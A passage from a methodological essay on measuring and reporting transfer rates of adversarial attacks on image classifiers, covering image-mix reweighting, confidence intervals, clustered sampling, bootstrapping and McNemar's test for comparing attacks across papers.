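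### Correcting for the mix

If a test set consists of several groups of images, its transfer rate is the weighted average of the rates in the groups:

$$R = \sum_k w_k r_k,$$

where $w_k$ is group $k$'s share of the images and $r_k$ its transfer rate. Suppose that fragile images transfer 70% of the time and all others 30%. A set with 80% fragile images then has a rate of $0.8 \times 70\% + 0.2 \times 30\% = 62\%$. A set with 20% fragile images has a rate of 38%.

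With two groups of images, the transfer rates on two test sets differ by the difference in their shares of fragile images times the difference between the group rates, here $0.6 \times 40 = 24$ points. If the group rates were instead the measured PGD rates from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, 44% and 14%, the same two test sets, with 80% and 20% fragile images, would give transfer rates of 38% and 20%.

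The simplest remedy is to report the rate and the number of images for each group. Readers can then see that both sets have the same group rates, 70% and 30%, and work out the overall rate for any other mix. An experimenter who needs a single figure can reweight both sets to a common mix. If half of the common mix is fragile images, both sets in the example give 50%. Each image's weight is its group's share of the common mix divided by the group's share of the test set. In the first set, each fragile image gets a weight of $0.5/0.8 = 0.625$, and each of the other images gets $0.5/0.2 = 2.5$.

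Equal shares of easy and hard images are convenient for comparing attacks, but a risk estimate needs the mix that attackers would send. The nearly even mix in Ozbulak and colleagues' study is also unsuitable for estimating risk, because their filter removed 62% of the validation images, and those probably include many more fragile ones.

Reweighting works only if images in the same group are about equally easy in both sets, which can be far from true when groups are broad. From DenseNet-121 to VGG-16, PGD's transfer rate was 61.4% in the highest quarter of $Q$ but 75.4% in the highest tenth. If one set's "easy" images come mainly from that top tenth and another's come evenly from the whole quarter, their rates will still differ after reweighting. Narrower groups reduce the problem but leave fewer images in each, so a few images with large weights can make the result unstable. If a set has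 no images from one of the groups, reweighting cannot estimate that group's rate for the set.

### Which model's margin to use

An image has a different margin for every model, so the experimenter has to decide which model's margin defines the groups. Ozbulak and colleagues counted an image as fragile if a disturbance changed the label given by any of their seven models, so the weakest models largely determined which images counted as fragile. Gaussian noise changed SqueezeNet's label on 36% of the 19,025 images, or about 6,850, which would be about 71% of the fragile group. The three kinds of disturbance together changed ViT-L's label on at most about 5% of the images.

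SqueezeNet and ViT-L probably changed places because of how the images were grouped. The "other" images are by definition those on which SqueezeNet withstood every disturbance, so they lie unusually far from SqueezeNet's boundary. They need not lie unusually far from ViT-L's, because noise rarely changed ViT-L's label anyway. The grouping therefore makes SqueezeNet look much better on these images than on the rest, but it has much less effect on ViT-L's results. Grouping the images by ViT-L's margin instead might have changed the comparison considerably.

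When the target stays the same and only the attack or the test images change, the target's margin is the natural choice, since an example transfers by crossing the target's boundary. Measuring this margin requires the target's class probabilities, or at least the ability to query the target with noisy images. The surrogate's margin is easier to obtain, but Levy and colleagues' attempts to rank images with the surrogate alone suggest it is less reliable.

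Grouping images by the target model's margin is a bad way to compare defences, because a defence may work by increasing that margin. Suppose that 80% of images have a small margin on an undefended model and 20% do on the defended one. On both models, the transfer rate is 70% for small-margin images and 30% for large-margin ones. The defence therefore lowers the overall rate from 62% to 38%. If the experimenter groups the images by each model's own margin and weights the groups equally, both models come out at 50%, and the benefit of the defence disappears.

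Targets can be compared only if each image stays in the same group for all of them. In *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples*, Raina and Gales (2023) call an image attackable if a very small change is enough to fool a model, and they try to identify such images independently of any one model's design or training. The texture measure goes further and uses no classifier. But no label can be equally good for every target, because models disagree about which inputs are easy. For example, Idika and Akturk found images whose adversarial examples worked well against only one of their three networks.

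I think the best compromise is to average the margins, or the values of $Q$, over several reference models that are not among the targets. Averaging ranks is safer than averaging raw values, because a model that generally has low confidence would otherwise dominate the result. The reference models should include different designs, since a target that resembles them will show a larger gap between the easy and hard groups than other targets. The experimenter should name the reference models and publish each image's group, so that others can repeat the comparison with different reference models.

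## How many inputs to use and how to state the uncertainty

Even random draws from one pool of images contain slightly different mixes of easy and hard images, so they give different transfer rates. In the best-known measurement of this, Ozbulak and colleagues drew 1,000 images at random from their 19,025, recorded the transfer rate, and repeated the draw 10,000 times. They chose 1,000 because it seemed to be the most common number in the ImageNet studies they had surveyed. The highest and lowest rates for the same two models were up to 12.5 percentage points apart, and they concluded that even random sampling can lead to conflicting results. Chance alone predicts a gap of almost the same size.

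### Ten thousand random draws

With one adversarial example per image, each image contributes a 0 or a 1. If the transfer rate over the whole pool is $p$, an image drawn at random contributes a 1 with probability $p$, however much the images differ from each other. Half of the images might always transfer and the other half never, or every image might transfer half of the time. In both cases the number of successes among 1,000 random images varies like the number of heads in 1,000 coin tosses. The typical deviation of the measured rate from the true one is the standard error:

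$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a transfer rate of $p = 50\%$ measured on $n = 1{,}000$ images, the standard error is 1.58 percentage points. Drawing the images without repeats from a pool of $N$ multiplies the standard error by about $\sqrt{1 - n/N}$, which gives 1.54 points for a pool of 19,025.

The highest of 10,000 such draws is on average about 3.85 standard errors above the true rate, and the lowest is equally far below it, so the expected gap between them is about 7.7 standard errors, or 12 points. The table applies this calculation to the rates in the paper's supplement; the paper does not include the calculation itself. The "middle half" leaves out the quarter of images in the pool with the lowest $Q$ and the quarter with the highest.

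| Surrogate and target | Attack | Pool | Average rate | Lowest and highest of 10,000 draws | Gap (points) | Gap expected from chance (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B to ViT-L | PGD | All images | 44.7% | 38.7% and 51.2% | 12.5 | 11.8 |
| AlexNet to SqueezeNet | PGD | All images | 47.8% | 41.2% and 54.8% | 13.6 | 11.8 |
| DenseNet-121 to VGG-16 | PGD | All images | 33.6% | 27.2% and 39.8% | 12.6 | 11.2 |
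| ViT-L to AlexNet | CW | All images | 12.5% | 6.1% and 18.2% | 12.1 | 7.8 |
| ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | MI-FGSM | All images | 68.6% | 64.2% and 72.3% | 8.1 | 11.0 |
| ViT-B to ViT-L | PGD | Middle half | 42.0% | 37.8% and 45.4% | 7.6 | 11.4 |

The well-known 12.5-point gap is for PGD from ViT-B to ViT-L, and chance accounts for nearly all of it. The largest gap in the supplement is 13.6 points. Across the supplement's seven model pairs, PGD's gap also averages 12.5 points, compared with 11.2 expected by chance.

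Some of the other gaps are not what simple random draws would produce. The lowest CW rate from ViT-L to AlexNet is more than six standard errors below the average, which should happen less than once in a billion draws. The MI-FGSM gap from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 is clearly too narrow. Differences between images can't explain either result, since they don't affect the spread of simple random draws. Either the draws weren't simple random ones or the tables contain errors, so the PGD figures may be unreliable too.

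The gap between the highest and lowest transfer rates is also a poor measure of uncertainty, because it grows with the number of draws. For the ViT pair, it would be about 8 points with 100 draws and 15 with a million. A more useful measure is how much two experimenters' results would differ if each drew 1,000 images once. At a transfer rate near 50%, they would differ by less than about 4.3 points in 95% of cases.

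Random sampling therefore adds modest error to the measured transfer rate. Selecting inputs can add much more, since PGD's rate differed by 70 points between the lowest and highest tenths of $Q$. A larger sample reduces chance variation but not the bias from selection. For example, 5,000 images from a source with too many easy ones give a precise but biased estimate.

### Trimming the extremes

Ozbulak and colleagues proposed stabilising results by dropping the images with the lowest and highest $Q$ before sampling. When they removed a quarter of the images at each end, the gap for the ViT pair fell from 12.5 to 7.6 points, which they took as a sign of greater stability.

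Trimming shrinks the pool from 19,025 images to 9,511, so random samples overlap more and resemble each other more. Together with the slightly lower average rate, this reduces the expected gap only from 11.8 to 11.4 points, which accounts for 0.4 points of the reported 4.9-point reduction.

The rest is hard to attribute to trimming. Each record is still a 0 or a 1, so the standard error depends only on the average rate, the sample size and the pool size. If the 10,000 draws from the trimmed pool had been simple random samples, more than 100 should have fallen outside the reported limits of 37.8% and 45.4%. That 7.6-point gap is about what 100 draws would produce. Ozbulak and colleagues do not comment on this. I would not rely on trimming to make a transfer rate more stable.

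Trimming also changes the quantity being measured. CW's average transfer rate from ViT-L to AlexNet was 12.5% over all images and 4.0% over the middle half, while PGD's fell only from 34.2% to 30.1%. PGD therefore looks 2.7 times as effective as CW on all images and 7.5 times as effective on the middle half.

The loss is worse for a risk estimate, because an attacker would prefer the images with the highest $Q$. Trimming removes the top quarter of images, where CW fooled AlexNet 41.5% of the time. A defender who saw only the 4.0% figure would badly underestimate an attacker who can choose images.

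An experimenter can get a steadier figure without discarding anything by fixing the mix of images in advance. For example, 1,000 images could consist of 250 from the lowest quarter of $Q$, 500 from the middle half and 250 from the highest quarter. Each draw then has the same proportions as the pool, and only the variation within the groups remains:

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_k w_k\, r_k(1 - r_k)}$$

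As before, $w_k$ is group $k$'s share and $r_k$ is its transfer rate. PGD's transfer rates from DenseNet-121 to VGG-16 were 10.2%, 31.4% and 61.4% in the three groups, so the standard error falls from 1.49 to 1.38 points. The same reduction would otherwise take about 175 more images.

The gain can be larger when the groups separate easy from hard inputs more sharply. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) studied evaluations in which software agents attempt programming tasks. The success rate had a standard deviation of 7.1 points across random draws of 40 tasks. Weighting the results to a fixed mix of difficulty levels lowered the standard deviation to about 5.5 points, the same reduction as adding about 27 random tasks.

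Weighting makes the estimate less precise when the sample's mix is far from the desired one. In the earlier example, reweighting a set with 80% fragile images to equal shares gives a standard error of 1.8 points for 1,000 images, because 200 of them then get half of the total weight. A set drawn with equal shares would need only 640 images for the same precision.

### An interval for a single rate

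*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting the standard error and the number of questions with any language model score. The same arithmetic applies to transfer rates, which are also averages of 0s and 1s. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured rate $\hat{p}$, which replaces the unknown $p$ in calculating the standard error. If someone repeated the experiment many times with new random images, about 95% of such intervals should contain the true rate.

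With few inputs, the usual 95% interval contains the true rate less than 95% of the time. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of evaluations with known true rates. With 100 questions, the intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The method also fails when the measured rate is 0% or 100%. If none of 100 adversarial examples transfers, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, as if the attack could never succeed.

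The Wilson interval avoids these problems. It contains every rate $p$ that is no more than 1.96 standard errors from the measured one, where the standard error comes from $p$ itself rather than from $\hat{p}$. Solving for $p$ gives

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}} \;\pm\; \frac{z}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}} \sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}$$

with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. The first term is the centre of the interval, which lies slightly closer to 50% than the measured rate, and the second is its half-width. For 0 successes in 100, the interval runs from 0% to 3.7%. In the simulations the Wilson interval came close to its nominal coverage even with small samples, and Bowyer and colleagues recommend either this interval or a simple Bayesian one.

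| Measured rate | 100 images | 1,000 images | 5,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40.4% to 59.6% (half-width 9.6 points) | 46.9% to 53.1% (3.1) | 48.6% to 51.4% (1.4) |
| 10% | 5.5% to 17.4% (6.0) | 8.3% to 12.0% (1.9) | 9.2% to 10.9% (0.8) |
| 2% | 0.6% to 7.0% (3.2) | 1.3% to 3.1% (0.9) | 1.6% to 2.4% (0.4) |

A hundred images are enough to tell a transfer rate of 20% from one of 60%, but not to separate rates that are much closer. A thousand give a usable risk estimate. At a rate near 50%, a 95% confidence interval with a half-width of 2 points requires about 2,400 images, and a half-width of 1 point requires about 9,600, because halving the interval takes four times as many images. Comparing two attacks on the same images can take fewer, because the two measured rates share some of the chance variation.

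The $n$ in these formulas is the number of images in the denominator, which can be much smaller than the number attacked. If an experimenter attacks 1,000 images but counts only the 492 that fooled the surrogate, the half-width at a rate of 50% is 4.4 points instead of 3.1. Rates over small groups are even less certain. Levy and colleagues recommend reporting the rate over the top-ranked 5% of examples, which is only 50 of 1,000. If 48 of those transfer, the interval runs from 87% to 99%.

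The factor $\sqrt{1 - n/N}$ belongs in an interval only if the experimenter cares only about the images in the pool. Someone who attacks all 19,025 images knows the rate for that pool exactly, apart from any randomness in the attack. But most readers want to know about new images of the same kind, and for that purpose the 19,025 images are a sample, with a standard error of about 0.36 points at a rate of 50%. The 1,000 ImageNet-compatible images are also only a sample, even though hundreds of papers have used them.

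In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) give Wilson intervals for their transfer attacks on commercial models that describe images in words. They tested each attack on 100 random pairs of a source image and a target image. An attack succeeded if the model described the altered source image much as it described the target image. One success rate was 64%, with an interval from 54.2% to 72.7%, the same limits that the formula above gives. Another was 97%, for which the usual interval would extend past 100% but the Wilson interval stops at 99.0%.

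They add that the intervals describe the uncertainty of a finite sample, "rather than variance across independently resampled evaluation sets". Taken literally, this is wrong, because a Wilson interval describes exactly the variation between randomly redrawn sets. The remark makes sense for sets collected in some other way. Their source images came from the 2017 competition, so the interval does not measure how often the attack would succeed on holiday snapshots or scanned documents.

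The interval also assumes a fixed definition of success. In one set of experiments, an attack counted as successful if an automatic score for the similarity of the two descriptions reached 0.3. One attack had a success rate of 70% at this threshold, with an interval from 60.4% to 78.1%. Raising the threshold to 0.5 lowered the rate to 31%.

### Several examples from one image

These formulas assume one example per image, but Katzir and Elovici's CIFAR-10 experiment used 100 examples from each of 100 images. On average, an example fooled 36% of the targets, with a standard deviation of 45 percentage points.

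Someone who treated the 10,000 examples as independent would calculate a standard error of $0.45/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.0045$, or less than half a point. But the experiment sampled only 100 images. With $m$ examples from each of $n$ images, the standard error of the mean is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_b^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{nm}},$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between images and $\sigma_w^2$ the variance among examples from the same image. Taking the published 0.19 for $\sigma_w$ gives $\sigma_b^2 = 0.45^2 - 0.19^2 = 0.166$ and a standard error of 0.041. The error on the mean of 0.36 is therefore about 4 points, nine times the naive figure, and a rough 95% interval runs from 0.28 to 0.44. (This is a calculation from the published figures, since the paper gives no standard error. Because it reports an average of standard deviations, the true error could be as low as 3.3 points.)

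The same calculation shows how best to spend a fixed number of examples:

| Images | Examples per image | Total examples | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 4.5 points |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 4.1 points |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 1.3 points |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.45 points |

Making 100 examples per image instead of one takes 100 times as much computation and reduces the error by less than half a point. One example from each of many images is a better use of computing time, unless the experimenter wants to study the variation within images, as Katzir and Elovici did.

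Language model evaluations have the same problem when questions come in groups. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that allowing for the groups tripled the standard error. Qiu tested a language model on school mathematics problems generated from templates. Across draws of 100 problems, the standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template and 9.2 points when ten templates supplied ten problems each.

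Survey statisticians summarise the loss as a design effect, the factor by which grouping multiplies the variance:

$$\mathrm{deff} = 1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

Here $\rho$ is the share of the variance that lies between groups. For the CIFAR-10 experiment, $\rho$ is about 0.82 and $m$ is 100, so the design effect is about 82. The 10,000 examples therefore give roughly the same precision as 120 independent ones.

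The simplest way to get a correct interval is to average the results for each image and then treat these averages as the data. Suppose four images have five adversarial examples each, and 5, 4, 0 and 0 of them transfer, for a rate of 45%. Treating the 20 examples as independent gives a standard error of 11 points. The four image averages are 1, 0.8, 0 and 0, and dividing their standard deviation by $\sqrt{4}$ gives a standard error of 26 points.

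A more flexible method is the bootstrap, which imitates new experiments by redrawing from the data. To resample whole images, the experimenter

1. draws as many images as the study has, at random and with replacement, so that some images appear more than once and others not at all;
2. takes all the examples from each drawn image, twice if the image came up twice;
3. calculates the transfer rate;
4. repeats this several thousand times and takes the range that holds the middle 95% of the rates.

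With the four images above, one draw might contain the first image twice and the third and fourth once each, which gives 10 successes in 20. Another might contain the second and third once each and the fourth twice, which gives 4 in 20. Redrawing single examples would mix successes and failures from different images and make the rate look far too stable. The package *evalci* (2026) includes a bootstrap of this kind for language model evaluations.

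The method needs a reasonable number of images, because it only resamples the ones in the study. In Qiu's tests on 100 mathematics problems, nominal 95% intervals from resampling whole templates contained the true score 97% of the time with 50 templates, 93% with 20 and 85% with 10. Intervals that ignored the templates contained it only 92%, 69% and 51% of the time. When there are few groups, Qiu suggests estimating $\rho$ from earlier results and widening the ordinary interval by a factor of $\sqrt{\mathrm{deff}}$, which restored coverage to at least 93%. But $\rho$ depends on the model and the data, and for transfer it probably depends on the attack too, so 0.82 may be a poor guess for PGD.

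Images can also be related to each other. A deepfake test set may contain many frames from each video, so the experimenter should resample whole videos rather than individual frames. And when a benchmark averages the rates on several targets, the same images count several times. Wang and colleagues' averages cover 13 targets and 1,000 images, or 13,000 results each. For an average near 53%, the standard error would be about 0.4 percentage points if the results on different targets were unrelated, and almost 1.6 if every image fooled either all of the targets or none. The actual standard error is probably between these values, and the experimenter can estimate it by resampling images and keeping each image's 13 results together.

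### Variation that more images cannot remove

All of these intervals describe what would happen with new images and the same two trained models. Training the models again with different random starting weights would also change the rate, and no number of images reduces that variation. If $\sigma_s$ is the standard deviation of the rate between training runs, and the experimenter tests $k$ runs on the same $n$ images, the standard error is at most about

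$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_s^2}{k} + \frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

Suppose $\sigma_s$ is 3 points and $p$ is 50%. With one training run and 1,000 images, the standard error is 3.4 points. Using 5,000 images lowers it only to 3.1, but testing five training runs on the original 1,000 images lowers it to 2.1.

The figure of 3 points is invented, and the true size of $\sigma_s$ is largely unknown. Katzir and Elovici's two surrogates with different starting weights gave the same result for 80% of matched examples, so their overall rates could differ by anything from 0 points, if the disagreements cancelled out, to 20, if they all favoured one surrogate. An experimenter who trains several copies should report the rate for each. Someone who attacks one downloaded network can ignore $\sigma_s$ if the question concerns only that network, but shouldn't then present the result as a general fact about the network's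 design.

Uncertainty from the choice of models is harder to express as a standard error, because researchers do not draw models at random from a population. PGD examples from ResNet-50 fooled VGG-16 32% of the time and ViT-B 4% of the time. An average of the two rates would mostly reflect the decision to include one convolutional network and one transformer. Separate rates for each pair of models are more informative than an interval around their average.

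The Wilson interval accounts for only some of the randomness in an attack. It includes random choices made separately for every image, such as PGD's starting points or Ozbulak and colleagues' wrong classes, because these are part of the ordinary 0-or-1 variation. Other random choices affect all the images at once. An attack that trains a generator, or retrains the surrogate first, does so from one random start, and an unlucky start can weaken every example. To measure this effect, the experimenter has to repeat the whole attack, including the training, and report how much the rate varies.

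For the earlier invented example of 1,000 attacked images, a full statement could read: "The attack transferred on 47.0% of the 800 images that the target classified correctly before the attack (95% Wilson interval 43.6% to 50.5%). We used one adversarial example per image, one training run of each model and one run of the attack."

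## Comparing attacks and defences across papers

In their February 2026 benchmark, Wang and colleagues made adversarial examples on ResNet-50 with MI-FGSM, and 53.4% of them fooled MobileNet-v2, a small image classifier. In an August 2026 paper on attacks that simulate a change of viewpoint, Liang and colleagues got 82.7% with the same attack, surrogate and target. Chance differences between image samples cannot explain the gap, because even if the two groups had drawn separate random sets of 1,000 images, the standard error of the difference would be only about 2 points.

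### One attack in three papers

The table adds a third source, the 2021 study by Ozbulak and colleagues. All the rates are for MI-FGSM with ResNet-50 as the surrogate.

| | Wang and colleagues | Liang and colleagues | Ozbulak and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source images | 1,000 ImageNet-compatible images | The same set | 19,025 ImageNet validation images |
| Filter | None | None stated | All seven models right before the attack |
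| Budget | 16/255 | 16/255 | 38/255 |
| Steps | Ten of 1.6/255 | Ten of 2/255 | A success at any step counts |
| Rate on VGG-16 | 57.9% | – | – |
| Rate on MobileNet-v2 | 53.4% | 82.7% | – |
| Rate on Inception v3 | 37.4% | 53.0% | – |
| Rate on ViT | 14.5% | 21.1% | – |
| Rate on PiT | 22.5% | 19.1% | – |
| Rate on DenseNet-121 | – | 84.4% | 68.6% |

The choice of photographs cannot explain the differences between the two 2026 papers, because both used the ImageNet-compatible set. The step size differs slightly. With steps of 2/255, a pixel that always moves in the same direction reaches its limit after eight steps instead of ten, which seems too small a change to add 29 points on MobileNet-v2. The image size differs more, as Wang and colleagues shrank every image to 224 by 224 pixels, while Liang and colleagues kept the original 299 by 299.

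The networks may differ too. Torchvision, a widely used library of trained image models, has updated its ResNet family. Wang and colleagues say the new versions were trained on more heavily altered images and are more robust, and recommend that researchers use the new versions. "ResNet-50" can therefore refer to networks with different weights in different papers, which would affect the adversarial examples made on them. The names ViT and PiT (two vision transformers) each cover several sizes of network, so even the targets may not match. These differences might explain why the gap is 29 points on MobileNet-v2 but 7 on ViT, and is reversed on PiT. The published tables don't give enough information to separate the effects of image size, weights and step size on the gap.

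The images may well matter in the comparison with Ozbulak and colleagues. Their rate on DenseNet-121 is 16 points below that of Liang and colleagues, although they allowed more than twice the budget and counted an example as a success if it worked at any step. They had removed every image that any of their seven models got wrong, which should by itself lower the rate. But they also pushed each image towards a randomly chosen wrong class, which could lower the rate too. The usual form of MI-FGSM only pushes the image away from the right class. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to run one group's attack, with its models and settings unchanged, on the other group's images.

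### Levels and rankings

Readers often need only the ranking of the attacks. Besides MI-FGSM, the two 2026 papers have seven attacks in common, all run from ResNet-50. They also share four target models, MobileNet-v2, Inception v3, ViT and PiT. The table gives each attack's average transfer rate over these four targets. All seven attacks change the image, the gradient or the surrogate at every step so that the adversarial example fits the surrogate less closely.

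| Attack | What it does at each step | Wang and colleagues | Liang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | Adds momentum only | 32.0% | 44.0% |
| TI | Smooths the gradient, to imitate shifted copies | 29.4% | 51.1% |
| DI | Resizes and pads the image at random | 47.6% | 57.7% |
| SIA | Transforms blocks of the image separately | 75.6% | 75.1% |
| DeCoWA | Warps the image | 78.9% | 77.0% |
| BSR | Shuffles and rotates blocks | 80.2% | 76.2% |
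| L2T | Searches for a good mix of transformations | 82.2% | 90.3% |
| OPS | Combines transformations with random changes | 95.8% | 92.7% |

The eight attacks rank in almost the same order in both papers, with only two of the 28 pairs reversed, even though TI's average differs by 22 points between the papers and SIA's by less than one. One reversed pair is BSR and DeCoWA, which are close together in both papers. The other is MI-FGSM and TI, where MI-FGSM leads by 2.6 points in the benchmark and trails by 7.1 in the other paper. Both papers used the same test images, so the choice of images does not explain this second reversal. Image size is a possible cause, since a smoothing filter of a given width covers a larger part of a smaller image.

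Liang and colleagues also ran seven attacks on the ImageNet-compatible images and on 1,000 images from CIFAR-10. They used the same settings on both datasets for their own two attacks, PIA and PIA-Mix. PIA transforms the image as if the camera had moved, and PIA-Mix alternates at random between PIA and SID, an earlier attack that resizes the image to several scales. The experiments on the two datasets share two surrogate designs, Inception v3 and MobileNet-v2. The figures are averages over all targets, including the surrogate itself.

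| Attack | Inception v3, ImageNet | Inception v3, CIFAR-10 | MobileNet-v2, ImageNet | MobileNet-v2, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TI | 48.8% | 59.2% | 51.0% | 74.2% |
| DI | 54.8% | 58.8% | 57.3% | 74.1% |
| BSR | 72.7% | 80.5% | 77.0% | 79.4% |
| SIA | 76.0% | 82.9% | 72.6% | 80.9% |
| SID | 77.9% | 81.9% | 80.6% | 81.2% |
| PIA | 78.9% | 84.8% | 80.7% | 83.2% |
| PIA-Mix | 80.3% | 87.3% | 82.7% | 85.0% |

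Kendall's $\tau$ measures how well two rankings agree. If $C$ pairs have the same order in both rankings and $D$ pairs have opposite orders,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D},$$

so 1 means the same ranking and −1 the reverse. Seven attacks form 21 pairs. With either surrogate, two pairs change places between the datasets, which gives $\tau = 17/21 \approx 0.81$. Leaving the surrogate's own results out of the averages doesn't change this. All the rates rise from ImageNet to CIFAR-10, while the spread between the best and worst attack with MobileNet-v2 falls from 32 points to 11.

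One of the reversals between the datasets comes mainly from the choice of targets rather than the images. TI trails DI by 6 points on ImageNet with either surrogate but is slightly ahead on CIFAR-10. The eight ImageNet targets are all undefended, whereas two of the four CIFAR-10 targets are adversarially trained. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, TI beats DI on those two (37.6% against 34.4%, and 35.7% against 33.5%) but loses to it on the ordinary target, MobileNet-v2 (77.3% against 78.5%). In the benchmark, TI also does worse than DI on every undefended model but much better on DiffPure, one of the defences.

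The other reversals involve SIA, which does relatively better on CIFAR-10. With MobileNet-v2 as the surrogate and Inception v3 as the target, SIA's success rate is 5 points below BSR's on ImageNet and half a point above it on CIFAR-10, where both succeed on nearly every image. Attacks that cut a picture into blocks may well behave differently on pictures of 32 by 32 pixels. But Liang and colleagues needed separate networks for CIFAR-10, which could explain the change instead.

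*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) makes a larger comparison on the same two datasets, with nine attacks and 181 models. When the examples are made on undefended surrogates and tested on undefended targets, 11 of the 36 pairs of attacks switch order between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet ($\tau = 0.39$). AutoAttack, a standard test for attackers with full access to a model, falls from second place to seventh. When the examples are made on a defended surrogate and tested on defended targets, only 2 pairs switch order ($\tau = 0.89$).

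The images change in the same way in both comparisons, and the budget drops from 8/255 to 4/255 in both, so neither change scrambles the order by itself. The surrogates are a more likely cause. In the undefended case, Fenaux and colleagues used the surrogates specified in each attack's original paper, where it named any, so the surrogates could differ between attacks. In the defended case, all nine attacks on a given dataset used the same surrogate.

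Attacks with clearly different transfer rates also ranked in the same order on both of Serrano and colleagues' sets of faces, and on both the easy and hard photographs of Ozbulak and colleagues. But most claims of progress concern attacks that are only a point or two apart, and these comparisons provide little evidence about whether attacks that close would keep their order.

### New attacks that lose to older ones

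When Wang and colleagues ran more than a hundred published attacks under common settings, some did worse than established attacks of the same type. The established attack VMI-FGSM, which steadies MI-FGSM by also taking gradients at random points near the image, had an average success rate of 52.7% over 13 models. The benchmark lists 21 gradient-based attacks after it, and ten of them had lower averages, including AI-FGTM at 36.3% and AdaMSI-FGM at 39.9%. Among attacks that transform the image, DEM, which averages gradients over copies of different sizes, reached 68.1%, and several later methods scored lower.

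Wang and colleagues used the same images throughout, so their benchmark doesn't show whether favourable images had made the newer attacks look good. They note that many earlier papers used the same set. They argue instead that the newer attacks looked good because researchers left strong competitors out of their comparisons, and that some compared image-transformation methods only with gradient-based attacks, which tend to be weaker.

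A low rank in the benchmark does not necessarily contradict the original paper either. I-FGS²M changes how far I-FGSM moves each pixel value and uses no momentum. It averaged 31.4%, well below VMI-FGSM but above plain I-FGSM's 27.7%, so the change may well help as its inventors claimed.

Rankings can also mislead because attacks differ in how much computation they need. Wang and colleagues gave nearly all the untargeted attacks ten steps, but some attacks need far more computation per step than others. In timings by Liang and colleagues, BSR took 0.73 seconds per image and L2T took 8.1, because L2T may use up to 225 altered copies of the image at each step, while BSR uses 20. L2T has the higher average in both papers, but that doesn't show whether it would still win with equal computing time. Wang and colleagues recommend that researchers report how much computation their attacks use.

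### Two attacks on the same images

When two attacks run on the same images, the experimenter can compare their results image by image. Suppose attack A fools the target on 620 of 1,000 images and attack B fools it on 600 of the same images.

| | B fools the target | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A fools the target | 570 | 50 |
| A fails | 30 | 350 |

The 920 images on which both succeed or both fail say nothing about which attack is better. Only the other 80 do. If the attacks were equally good, each of these would be as likely to go to A as to B, like the toss of a coin. McNemar's exact test asks how often 80 tosses would give a split at least as uneven as 50 to 30. With $b$ images that only A wins and $c$ that only B wins, the probability is

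$$p = 2 \sum_{k=\max(b,c)}^{b+c} \binom{b+c}{k} \frac{1}{2^{\,b+c}}$$

when $b$ and $c$ differ. Here it is about 0.03, so chance alone would seldom produce so uneven a split. The difference of 2 points has a standard error of about 0.9, and its 95% interval runs from roughly 0.3 to 3.7 points.

If the experimenter had instead tested A on one random set of 1,000 images and B on another, the same difference would have a standard error of

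$$\sqrt{\frac{0.62 \times 0.38}{1{,}000} + \frac{0.60 \times 0.40}{1{,}000}} \approx 0.022,$$

or 2.2 points. A 2-point lead would then be no evidence that A is better. Matching the precision of the paired test would take about 6,000 images in each set.

A reader cannot run McNemar's test from two published percentages, because the test needs the number of images on which only attack A succeeds ($b$) and the number on which only attack B succeeds ($c$). Suppose A succeeds on 62.0% of 1,000 images and B on 60.0% of the same images. These rates give a $p$ of about 0.33 if $b = 200$ and $c = 180$, but about two in a million at the extreme where $b = 20$ and $c = 0$. A paper that compares attacks should therefore report $b$ and $c$.

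*ARMOR++* (Korgialas, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares two attacks on deepfake detectors using the same 713 fake images. The new attack fooled a target 44.3% of the time and its predecessor 39.6%. The Wilson intervals for these rates overlap, and a test that treated the results as coming from separate images would give a $p$ of about 0.07. But only the new attack succeeded on 74 images and only the old one on 40, and McNemar's exact test, which uses this pairing, gives a $p$ of 0.0019. Overlapping intervals are therefore a poor reason to call two attacks equal when they ran on the same images.

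Korgialas and colleagues ran each attack three times and recorded the majority result for each image, so that each of the 713 images counted once rather than three times. They also compared the new attack with 12 others. If 12 independent tests each have a 5% chance of finding a difference where there is none, the chance of at least one false alarm is 46%. To limit this risk, they used the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which compares the smallest $p$ value with 0.05/12, the next smallest with 0.05/11 and so on up to 0.05, stopping at the first that is too large. All 12 differences remained significant after the correction.

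Bigger benchmarks produce more false positives, because they compare more pairs of attacks. The 27 gradient-based attacks in the tables of Wang and colleagues form 351 pairs. If all 27 were equally good, about 18 of those pairs would still have a $p$ below 0.05 on average.

The standard deviation across repeated runs can leave out the variation that comes from the choice of images. Liang and colleagues ran their attacks five times to check that the improvements were robust. PIA's transfer rate from ResNet-50 to ViT was 60.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.39 points. But all five runs used the same 1,000 images, so the 0.39 measures only the variation from random choices within the attack. The standard error from the draw of images is about 1.5 points. The repeated runs therefore don't show whether a lead of about one point would hold on new images.

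### Defended and undefended models

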